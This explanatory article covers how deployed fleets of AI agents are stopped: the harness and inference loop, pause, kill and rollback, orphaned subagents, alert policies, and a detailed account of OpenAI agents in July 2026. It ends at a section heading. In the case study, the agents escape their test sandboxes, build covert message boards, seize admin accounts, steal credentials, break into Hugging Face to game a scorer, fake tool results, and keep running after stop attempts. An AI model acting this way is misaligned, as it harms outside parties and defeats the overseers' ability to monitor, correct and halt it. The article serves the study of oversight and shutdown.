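# Stopping thousands of concurrently deployed copies of an AI agent

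## What a running agent consists of, and what stopping it means

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as searching, editing files, sending messages and spending money. A company can run thousands of copies of the same program at once, each doing a different job for a different customer. Stopping all the copies is harder than switching off a machine because they run on many computers and hold credentials for other companies' systems, where many of them will have unfinished work when the order to stop arrives.

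An *instance* is one running copy of the agent, with its own task, context and permissions. A *fleet* is all the instances running at one time on the same model or under the same operator. A *stop order* is an instruction, sent through any channel, for some set of instances to stop acting. Looking at the parts of a single instance is the easiest way to see what a stop order has to reach.

### One step of an agent

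An agent has two parts, a model and a *harness*. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the model proposes the next step, while the harness determines what the model sees, what it can do, what the agent keeps between steps and how errors get caught.

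Suppose Dana asks a travel company's agent for a flight from Leeds to Lisbon on 9 March and three nights in a hotel, for under £900. The harness runs on the travel company's server and offers the model a few tools: search fares, buy a ticket, reserve a room, send an email, set a timer. The agent has already compared fares. Its next step goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context (its standing instructions, Dana's request, the list of tools, the fares found so far) and sends it to the server that hosts the model.
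2. The server runs the model on that text to produce the next output, which is *inference*. The output is a *tool call*, a structured request that the harness do something: here, buy a seat on a particular flight in Dana's name.
3. The harness reads the tool call and sends a purchase request to the airline, along with a *credential*, in this case a token that lets it charge the travel company's account.
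4. The airline issues a ticket and takes the money. This is an *external effect*, a change outside the agent's own memory.
5. The harness adds the airline's confirmation to the context, and the cycle starts again.

The loop ends when the model returns a final message instead of a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so the server need not store it between requests. Between steps, the instance persists in the transcript and files, which the harness keeps. There is no "Dana's agent" on the model's server to switch off, apart perhaps from some cached computation.

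*How tool use works*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." The guide also says that Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where one request can set off several searches before the customer's harness receives any response. A harness that checks for a stop order between steps cannot check until that response arrives.

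### Inference, harness and effects end separately

Because the model only produces output, cutting off inference doesn't by itself stop the rest of the agent. If the travel company revoked its access to the model, or the model's provider shut the model down, Dana's harness would get an error at its next request, and no new tool calls would come from that model. But a purchase request already on its way to the airline would still go through. A harness with more than one model behind it could send the next request to another. The harness itself is an ordinary program, so it would keep doing whatever its code prescribes when a request fails, which is often to wait and try again.

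Killing the harness stops the model's output from turning into actions through that harness, because no program is reading it any more. The airline still processes the request it has already received. The harness may also be restarted. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service that keeps the log of everything an agent has done outside the harness, so that when a harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. This makes the service more reliable, but it also means that an agent may continue after an operator's monitoring screen shows that its process has died.

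The agent's effects remain after inference and the harness have stopped. Dana still has a ticket, and the travel company still has a charge on its account. An operator can prevent further effects by withdrawing the credential or by blocking the agent's requests at a *gateway*, a service outside the agent through which they must pass. The existing ticket has to be cancelled and refunded, which requires a new action. Engineers call an action that offsets a completed one a *compensation*.

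*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, argues that output in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking its credentials, closing its account, or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. This seems right, but only while the agent cannot reach the program or its credentials. In an early version of its hosted service, Anthropic ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. Anyone who tricked the model into reading them out could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Anthropic then moved the credentials into a vault. A separate proxy now fetches them for calls to outside services, and the harness never holds them.

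### From one instance to a fleet

Suppose the travel company runs 4,000 of these agents. They share one set of weights, the numbers that define the model, and almost nothing else. At noon, some are waiting for inference, some have sent a purchase request that hasn't been answered, and others are waiting for a customer to reply. A few are not running but have set a timer to check a fare at six o'clock. The agents are on different machines, act for different people, hold different credentials and are at different points in their work.

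Fleets approaching this size already exist. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the developer Jarred Sumner used hundreds of agents in parallel to move a software project to another programming language in eleven days. The new version has about 750,000 lines. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment involved about 1,200 of them, by Perez's account.

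Because the instances share weights, the provider can withdraw the model from all of them at once. This also cuts off customers who have nothing to do with the problem, and it stops only inference. The travel company can kill its harnesses, the firm that rents it servers can disconnect them, and the airline can refuse its credential. Perez contrasts this with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone present can press to stop the whole machine. For agents, Perez argues, the developer, the deploying company and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. This describes the travel company well but is too strong for a laboratory running its own model on its own machines, though even there the effects may lie in someone else's systems.

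A fleet can also grow while an operator is counting it, because agents can start other agents. A *subagent* is an instance that another agent starts to do part of its task, and in many harnesses starting one is an ordinary tool call. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, lists tools to spawn, list, wait for and terminate subagents alongside tools for reading files and searching the web. Not every harness has them. *SkVM* (2026), a study of how agent skills carry over between harnesses, distinguishes harnesses that can run independent subagents concurrently from those that can run only one task at a time.

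Dana's agent might hand the hotel search to a subagent while it deals with the flight. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes how this works in the company's hosted service. A coordinating agent can start other agents, or copies of itself, with up to 25 threads running at once. Each subagent has its own context, but they all share the same files and credential vault. If the operator sends an interrupt without specifying a thread, it goes only to the coordinator's thread. To stop the hotel search as well, the operator has to send an interrupt that specifies the subagent's thread.

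Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write a script that launches many subagents in the background. The script, rather than the model's context, then holds the plan. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes background sessions that keep running with no terminal attached, so closing the window does not stop them.

### Pause, kill and rollback

People use "stop" for several operations that leave an agent in quite different conditions.

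A *pause* is a stop that keeps the instance's state so that it can resume. Anthropic's *Session event stream* documents such an interrupt for the hosted service. It ends any model response in progress at once, but tool calls that are still running can delay the interrupt. The session then goes idle, and the service keeps its history and saves a checkpoint of its sandbox (the closed-off environment where the agent runs code). A new message resumes the session. After a pause, the agent still has Dana's shortlist of hotels, but the prices may have changed.

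An idle status is not enough to confirm that a pause worked. In the hosted service, an idle session shows the same reason code whether the agent finished its turn or an operator interrupted it. Anthropic's *Session operations* also warns that a session can be idle while a workflow run, a batch of background work that it started, is still open. An interrupt does not end such a run.

A *kill* ends the instance's process without waiting for it to finish, which can leave a gap in the record. If Dana's harness is killed after sending the purchase request but before recording the reply, the ticket exists, but the agent's log shows only the request. Killing can also take time. When a user stops a workflow run in Claude Code, some of its agents' processes may still be running afterwards. Claude Code won't relaunch the workflow until they have exited, so that two copies of the same agents cannot work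 at the same time.

On the hosted service, an operator has to interrupt a running session before deleting it. Deletion removes the session's record, events and sandbox, but Anthropic notes that it leaves the agent's long-term memory stores and the credential vault untouched. Deleting Dana's session therefore does not withdraw the agent's authority to charge the account.

A *rollback* is a return to an earlier state, and the word means little until one says which state. There are three candidates.

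Rolling back the model version sends the agent's requests to an older model. This changes the agent's later behavior but does not undo what it has already done, so Dana's ticket and the existing transcript stay as they are. The rollback may not affect agents that are already running. In Anthropic's hosted service, a session's model configuration cannot change after the session starts, so a company that selects an older model in its agent's settings changes only the sessions it starts afterwards.

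Rolling back an agent's saved state returns the instance to an earlier point in its history. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides that state into four stores: the working context the model sees, the full history of the session, the memory that persists across sessions, and the environment of files, processes and pages on which the agent acts. A rollback can restore one store and miss another. For instance, rewinding Claude Code restores files the agent edited directly, but Anthropic cautions that the feature does not track changes the agent made by running shell commands. The equivalent feature for developers also does not track subagents' edits.

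State from abandoned work can also remain on the model's server. Shah and Kathrotia audited cached computation that remained after an agent had abandoned a line of work. In 25 of 63 cases, the cache changed a later decision even though the discarded text no longer appeared in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed the problem in every case. They expect it mainly on servers that keep a session's cache after the agent abandons the work.

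Dana faces a simpler danger, which is that the agent could buy her ticket twice. Suppose the operator restores the agent's saved state from just before the purchase. The transcript would then end with a list of fares and an instruction to book, so the obvious next step would be to buy a ticket.

Rolling back the outside world, which is what people usually mean by a rollback, is often impossible in the strict sense. The airline may cancel the ticket but keep a fee. The hotel may release the room. If the agent has emailed Dana's colleagues to say when she lands, it can only email them again. Shah and Kathrotia make the same point about agents that use live websites, where no one can roll back a submitted form or a sent message. Designers of such agents instead try to evaluate an action before the agent commits to it.

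### Why a fleet is harder to stop than an instance

An operator stopping a single instance can work through the list by hand, interrupting the agent, checking for subagents, looking up the ticket and removing the timer. Doing the same for 4,000 instances raises four difficulties.

The time between issuing a stop order and its taking effect on an instance is that instance's *propagation delay*. The delay varies because some instances are in the middle of a tool call when the order arrives, and others are on machines that the order reaches late. The fleet has stopped only when the slowest instance has. In Anthropic's service, the call that sends an interrupt returns as soon as the service has queued it, so the sender gets an acknowledgement before anything has stopped.

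A stop order can also fail on some instances. If it works on 99.9 per cent of 4,000 instances, four of them keep making bookings. The cause is sometimes ordinary software, such as a lost message or a supervising program that restarts stopped processes. The model may also keep producing tool calls after an instruction to stop, which matters most when the stop order is only text in the model's context and no control outside the model enforces it.

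Subagents make it hard to keep the register of running instances complete. An operator who stops every instance on the register at noon may miss any that start a minute later, and stopping a parent does not necessarily stop its children. An *orphan* is a process, subagent or tool call that keeps running after whatever started it has stopped. It may still have everything it needs to act, including the credentials it shared with its parent.

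The last part of a running agent is the state it has left outside itself. Perez observes that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. For the travel company, these are tickets, room reservations, emails and timers, spread across the systems of airlines and hotels that have received no stop order. Unless someone finds and removes the fare timers before they go off at six o'clock, they will start new instances to do the work of the old ones.

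## The OpenAI agents that had to be stopped twice in July 2026

On 5 July 2026 OpenAI shut down an internal service that its own agents had taken over. Two days later it restarted the agents' tests with new instances. The new instances broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and on 19 July OpenAI began stopping agents for a second time. Ten days later it was still finding copies of the model to shut down. This is the best documented stop of a large fleet, mainly because OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates many of the events to the minute.

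The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Each instance worked in its own sandbox, with no direct access to the internet and no approved way to contact the others. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the instances that caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use.

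All these sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a shared service from which the instances installed software packages. The instances could also write to it, so one could leave something there for another to find.

### The first stop

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, creating a message board. By 26 May, some had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs of both the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

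On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI does not explain why.

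The run went on for another week, during which the agents installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on the Artifactory server. Late on 4 July their traffic overwhelmed the service and took it down. The first stop began with this outage rather than with a decision that the agents were dangerous.

While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no person had created, along with repositories and add-ons that no one had authorized. They took Artifactory offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A replacement was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after the responders opened a security incident. It blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and limited the kinds of request they could send. OpenAI also stopped giving new workloads the password that all the instances had shared.

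The replacement started with an empty cache, so the messages disappeared. OpenAI calls this a side effect of the rebuild. It had paused some evaluations while it investigated, but it does not say whether it killed every instance that was running at the time. On 6 July, before the cybersecurity tests resumed, there were three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service. If agents made them, part of the fleet was still active.

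### The restart

OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The fullest account of the following week is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many with budgets large enough to run for days.

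Some agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon they were leaving each other messages in one part of Artifactory. At about 23:00 UTC, an agent that did not know about those messages started a second board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help by creating a folder with its message as the name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the second board.

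About 1,200 agents used this second board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched, but an operator could no longer deal with them one at a time as separate instances. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer instance with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work to many others. Some agents also left orphaned scripts that posted to the board after the agents' own runs had ended.

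The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They went to Hugging Face mainly to find information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and finished days earlier.

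At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The investigators identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, all of which had ended by then. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped. They suspect that an outside process killed them, because they saw no sign that the agents expected to run out of budget together, but they did not examine how the transcripts ended. Nobody seems to have intended a mass stop. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials that afternoon and downloaded its source code shortly after midnight. Any agent could still use the credentials already on the board.

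### Hugging Face shuts the agents out

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems on 13 July. It could not stop the agents themselves, which were running on OpenAI's machines, so it could only cut off their access to its systems. Neither company yet knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the main steps: it closed the route the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution.

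The agents had also been working from a sandbox that someone else had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and left open to the public. Hugging Face asked Modal to lock the agents out of that too. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the last of which took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

For Hugging Face, this stop was successful, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read support that conclusion. But the agents kept running. One attributed its errors to an overloaded server and decided to wait for it to recover. Another reported to the board that a credential had stopped working. Others had already turned back to OpenAI's own network, and they used a different flaw to regain administrator control of Artifactory there on the morning of 13 July.

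Hugging Face's responders wanted to use AI to analyze the logs, but The Stack reports that the safeguards on commercial American models hindered this because the models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Other companies in the same position could expect the same difficulty. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines.

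### The second stop

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack separately, starting from an alert about Artifactory on 19 July. The table gives OpenAI's account of what followed.

| Date (UTC where a time is given) | Time since the alert | Event |
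|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | – | A monitoring tool flags unusual use of identities linked to Artifactory |
| 19 July, 17:37 | 5½ hours | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, first hours | About half a day | Responders terminate six pods, disable 311 repositories and remove 22 administrator accounts, all of which agents had created or used |
| 20 July | 1 day | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running at all and cuts off the sandboxes' outbound network access |
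| 23 July | 4 days | Staff report that all workloads on the research model's family have shut down, and OpenAI locks down the weights |
| 25 July | 6 days | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the research model and on models derived from it |
| 29 July | 10 days | OpenAI shuts down a further checkpoint from the same family |

In the five and a half hours before the first run stopped, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store that OpenAI used for its research systems. They also took control of a machine running Artifactory, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping runs. The alert concerned odd behavior by an internal service, and connecting this with ExploitGym took time. OpenAI does not say how the delay was divided between finding the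 cause, deciding whether to stop the runs, and stopping them.

The cleanup on 20 July shows how much a fleet can leave behind in two weeks. The six pods, which are groups of containers that each run as a unit on a cluster of machines, were programs that the agents had started for themselves. The 311 repositories had carried the message board. Any of the 22 accounts could have let an agent back in after its run had ended. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised, and started to rebuild the whole cluster.

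That same day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, which was how OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week earlier.

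After 20 July, OpenAI had to stop the model rather than just the test, because the same weights could be running in other experiments. This went less smoothly than the dates in the table suggest. If all workloads on the model's family had shut down by 23 July, it is unclear what training and inference OpenAI still had to stop on 25 July. The two entries may cover different kinds of work, or the earlier one may have been wrong, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

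The 29 July checkpoint is better evidence that the stop was incomplete. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and a single training run can produce many. This one had little traffic, and OpenAI does not report that it did any harm or even that it was running agents, but it had stayed in service for six days after staff reported the whole family shut down. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. It is also building a tool that can halt workloads by type.

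None of this took OpenAI's products offline, although one of the two models involved was on sale to the public. OpenAI did slow its research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. Despite its headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had paused "some aspects" of training. The pause applied to the latest models that OpenAI meant to release, and gave staff time to strengthen the research systems and extend monitoring.

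OpenAI also took a measure closer to a stop order for a fleet. Immediately after the incident, it paused inference on its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving its next model, Astra. The slowdown was partly a response to the July incident and partly due to concern about Astra's hacking ability.

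### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. To check whether the transcripts covered the agents that used the board, they picked 100 of its messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Their data therefore seems to include nearly all the agents that used the board that week, though some transcripts have gaps.

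Their count of about 1,200 agents is firmer than their count of about 700 attackers, because it is close to the result of a plain text search, which found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board. The count of attackers depends on judgments by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, which read the transcripts and classified what each agent was doing. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to this model. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

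The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had faked the result of at least one tool call, apparently to test the technique. Before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had held administrator rights that might have let them edit it, but the investigators found no successful edits.

The investigation's scope is the more serious limit for anyone studying how to stop a fleet. OpenAI set its dates as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July. They did not assess OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they note. Their work independently supports the account of what agents did after the restart and when Hugging Face shut them out, but OpenAI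 is the only source for the decision of 27 June and every step in the table.

### Why the first stop did not hold

The 5 July stop removed a server, its messages, a set of credentials and one known flaw. When the tests resumed, OpenAI was still running the same research model on the same benchmark, with a shared service that every instance could write to. New instances had a message board again within about a day.

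OpenAI's incomplete repairs to Artifactory explain how the agents regained internet access, which they did through flaws that remained open, but they don't explain the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could create the folders that served as messages with only the minimal permissions it needed to install packages. Artifactory's makers had not designed it to keep its users from noticing one another, so fixing every flaw in the software could still have left the agents a way to exchange messages.

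The behavior also didn't depend on the old messages, which OpenAI had erased. The agent that started the main board was unaware even of the other board that agents had started a few hours earlier. Agents thus started two boards independently within a day, which suggests that these models were quite likely to look for each other when they got stuck.

Training may have made this more likely. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the first board and reaching the internet through Artifactory. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply as training went on. It concludes that training rewarded the habit and probably made the model more likely to think of using a message board. If so, wiping the server could not have removed the habit, because it was in the weights that every new instance used.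 This is OpenAI's inference about its own model, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose.

The models' weights cannot fully explain what happened either. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The test that OpenAI restarted gave many instances an apparently impossible job and a great deal of time to spend on it. After the incident, OpenAI found that models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Changing the setting before 7 July might therefore have helped, even without a new model.

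On 19 July, in a different test run, agents using another of OpenAI's internal models found a stolen signing key and code for forging administrator credentials, both of which earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache. The new agents used them to make themselves administrators without repeating the original break-in.

The dates suggest that the storage OpenAI kept on 5 July was not the cause. Agents stole the signing key from the rebuilt service on 13 July, and nothing in either report suggests that any agent reached the preserved copy. The material was available because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the second wave of activity or cleaned up after it. Wijk and colleagues mention that a later set of agents also rediscovered the message board after 13 July and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had invented. A stop order that named only the research model would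 have missed the agents on the other model, which had inherited the research model's work.

We can only infer whether an earlier stop would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. Stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented a week of damage to Artifactory. But if OpenAI had then restarted the same model on the same tasks, as it did on 7 July, there is little reason to think that the agents would have behaved any better.

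## Deciding to stop: evidence, authority and deadlines

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew which test was causing the scanning on their network and still advised against stopping it, so a better off switch would have made no difference that day. Before a stop order is sent, someone with the authority to act has to judge that the evidence is good enough. The operator also needs a plan for when that person doesn't respond.

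*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out this planning problem almost three years before the July incident, for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Its scheme borrows from how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. The developer prepares to block particular users, limit how often anyone may use the model, remove a capability, forbid a type of use, or shut the model down. It monitors the model, carries out one of these measures when it has to, and then repairs the model and restores service.

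The developer makes most of the hard choices in advance, including what evidence will trigger each measure, who has the authority to order it, and what customers will use while the model is unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose customers' agents are found to be involved in a campaign to destabilize a small country. The head of the monitoring team takes the matter to the chief security officer, and they follow a plan already written for such a case. They cut the number of requests each customer can make per hour, but exempt a list of customers approved beforehand, such as emergency services. Without that list, someone would have had to decide during the emergency which customers could safely lose access to the model.

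The scheme works only where the developer controls access to the model, so it does not cover models whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues also expected companies to hesitate. Withdrawing a product costs money and damages the company's reputation, and a company that does so early may fall behind a less careful competitor. The decision of 27 June suggests that commercial pressure isn't the only obstacle, since the test involved no customers.

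### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI published a rule for its research that makes stopping the default response to a severe alert. Automated monitors check the models' reasoning and tool calls for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI says it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for violating a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and staff can end the experiment immediately. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

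This reverses the burden of proof. The alert of 27 June was accurate, so nobody could have shown it was false. Under the new rule, staff should therefore have paused the test, provided someone had rated an alert about scanning as severe.

The two half-hours run one after the other, so agents could keep running for an hour after a monitor first detected a problem. That would still be much faster than on 19 July, when OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. But the rule requires staff to pause "the relevant activity", and for much of that afternoon they did not know which activity was relevant. A deadline is of limited use unless staff can identify what to pause or are willing to pause everything that might be responsible.

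OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond "within a short period of time", though it has not said how long that is. According to its summary of the incident, its eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". As of August, neither plan had a completion date.

Authority was less settled than the deadline. OpenAI said it would clarify who can pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Approval to restart deserves as much attention as approval to stop, given what followed the restart of 7 July. OpenAI was also still writing the severity levels that determine which alerts trigger the deadline. The rule covers OpenAI's own research, so a travel company running agents on OpenAI's models would need its own rule.

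The monitors depend partly on the models' written reasoning. Forlini notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found such reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

Other large developers' safety frameworks mostly concern whether to develop or release a model. Perez found no provision in either Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for stopping a model that is already running. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, and Google DeepMind commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard does allow for halting or discontinuing a system, though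 Perez classes this as non-binding. Guidance in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 recommends a rollback plan and a way to turn features off.

These companies may have detailed response plans elsewhere, since a release policy is an unusual place for instructions to on-call staff. Anthropic can withdraw a model from all its customers, as it did with two models in June 2026 after a US government order. But on Perez's reading, an outsider could not learn from these frameworks who would decide to stop a running fleet, or on what evidence.

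### The cost of a false alarm

Thirty minutes is a compromise, because waiting gives a faulty fleet more time to do harm, but pausing at once interrupts a healthy fleet whenever the monitor raises a false alarm. The right balance depends heavily on how often false alarms occur, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose the travel company's monitor checks its 4,000 agents once an hour. Over 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months, the monitor detects four of the five emergencies that occur. During an emergency, the agents make £200,000 of bad bookings every half-hour. An unnecessary pause costs £20,000 in lost sales and restart work. If staff get half an hour to investigate before pausing the agents, they can recognise nine out of ten false alarms. The table compares a monitor that raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of hours without an emergency with one that does so in 0.1 per cent.

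| | 1% false alarm rate | 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that a given alert is real | 4 in 104 (about 4%) | 4 in 14 (about 29%) |
| **Pause at once:** cost of unnecessary pauses | £2,000,000 | £200,000 |
| **Investigate first:** cost of unnecessary pauses | £200,000 | £20,000 |
| **Investigate first:** harm during the half-hour | £800,000 | £800,000 |
| **Investigate first:** total | £1,000,000 | £820,000 |

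Investigating before pausing leads to half the losses of pausing at once with the first monitor, but four times the losses with the second. The first monitor raises no alert in about 99 per cent of healthy hours, yet about 96 per cent of its alerts are false because emergencies are so rare.

More generally, let R be the number of real alerts, H the harm done during the wait for each one, F the number of false alarms, s the share of false alarms that staff can clear in time, and C the cost of an unnecessary pause. Pausing at once is cheaper when R × H exceeds F × s × C. With the travel company's figures, the two sides are equal at about 44 false alarms. If the agents were breaking into another company's systems and doing £5 million of damage every half-hour, pausing at once would be cheaper with either monitor. This is a reason to have different rules for different kinds of alert, with no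 grace period for the worst.

The table does not account for staff dismissing a real alert. If that mistake let the fleet run for another day, it would cost £9.6 million, far more than any total in the table. Pausing first would not rule this out, because the same staff could misread the same evidence and restart the fleet.

### Automatic stops

One reason to let software stop a fleet is speed. On 19 July a program could have acted in seconds, if it had been able to identify what to stop. Another reason is that software can act when people fail to. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a subway station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button before an employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. An engineer who has to halt a colleague's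 expensive experiment at three in the morning has more reasons to hesitate than those riders did.

However, an automatic stop turns every false alarm into an interruption, which the travel company could not tolerate with its worse monitor. Some interruptions do damage, for instance when a hospital or a power company depends on the agents. Anyone who learns what triggers the alarm could also use it to take the whole fleet offline. An automatic stop works only if the monitor detects the problem, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that capable models or skilled attackers may evade standard monitoring. The software would then do nothing, and people would have to notice the problem some other way.

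An automatic pause is easier to justify than an automatic kill, because a mistaken pause mostly delays work, while a mistaken kill can also destroy the record of what each agent was doing. After a pause, people can decide whether to resume or kill the instances. The objection about hospitals still applies, so an operator would have to exempt some agents in advance or give their users a backup.

Under OpenAI's plan for unanswered alerts, staff get the first chance to act, and software takes over only if they don't respond. This would help if an engineer slept through an alert, but not in a case like 27 June, when staff responded and made the wrong decision.

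### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tried to measure how often people or software stop harmful AI systems of any kind, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers, following written definitions that Perez had fixed beforehand. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements under a set procedure and decided the hard cases personally.

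Perez counted 1,213 incidents after excluding those in which AI was incidental. In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 340 of those 972, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, infrastructure providers, government agencies and courts made the rest.

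The 80 per cent is not the chance that a stop order fails, because the database catalogs things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Many of the incidents also involved deepfakes, false information or biased classification, which have little in common with a fleet of agents.

Using language models as coders adds some uncertainty. For 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible for only 60 per cent. Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance, since most incidents fell into one category. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and found that five needed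 correcting. The 80 per cent figure probably holds despite these problems, because settling the disputed cases the other way would raise it to about 86 per cent.

Perez's explanation of why stops were missing is less well supported. Perez attributed 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent to a lack of legal or institutional authority. That figure depends heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, even though screening for them is also technically hard.

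For systems that acted with little supervision, the pattern reversed, and technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30 cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The study provides good evidence that people often fail to stop harmful AI systems, but very little about stopping thousands of software agents.

### What the law requires

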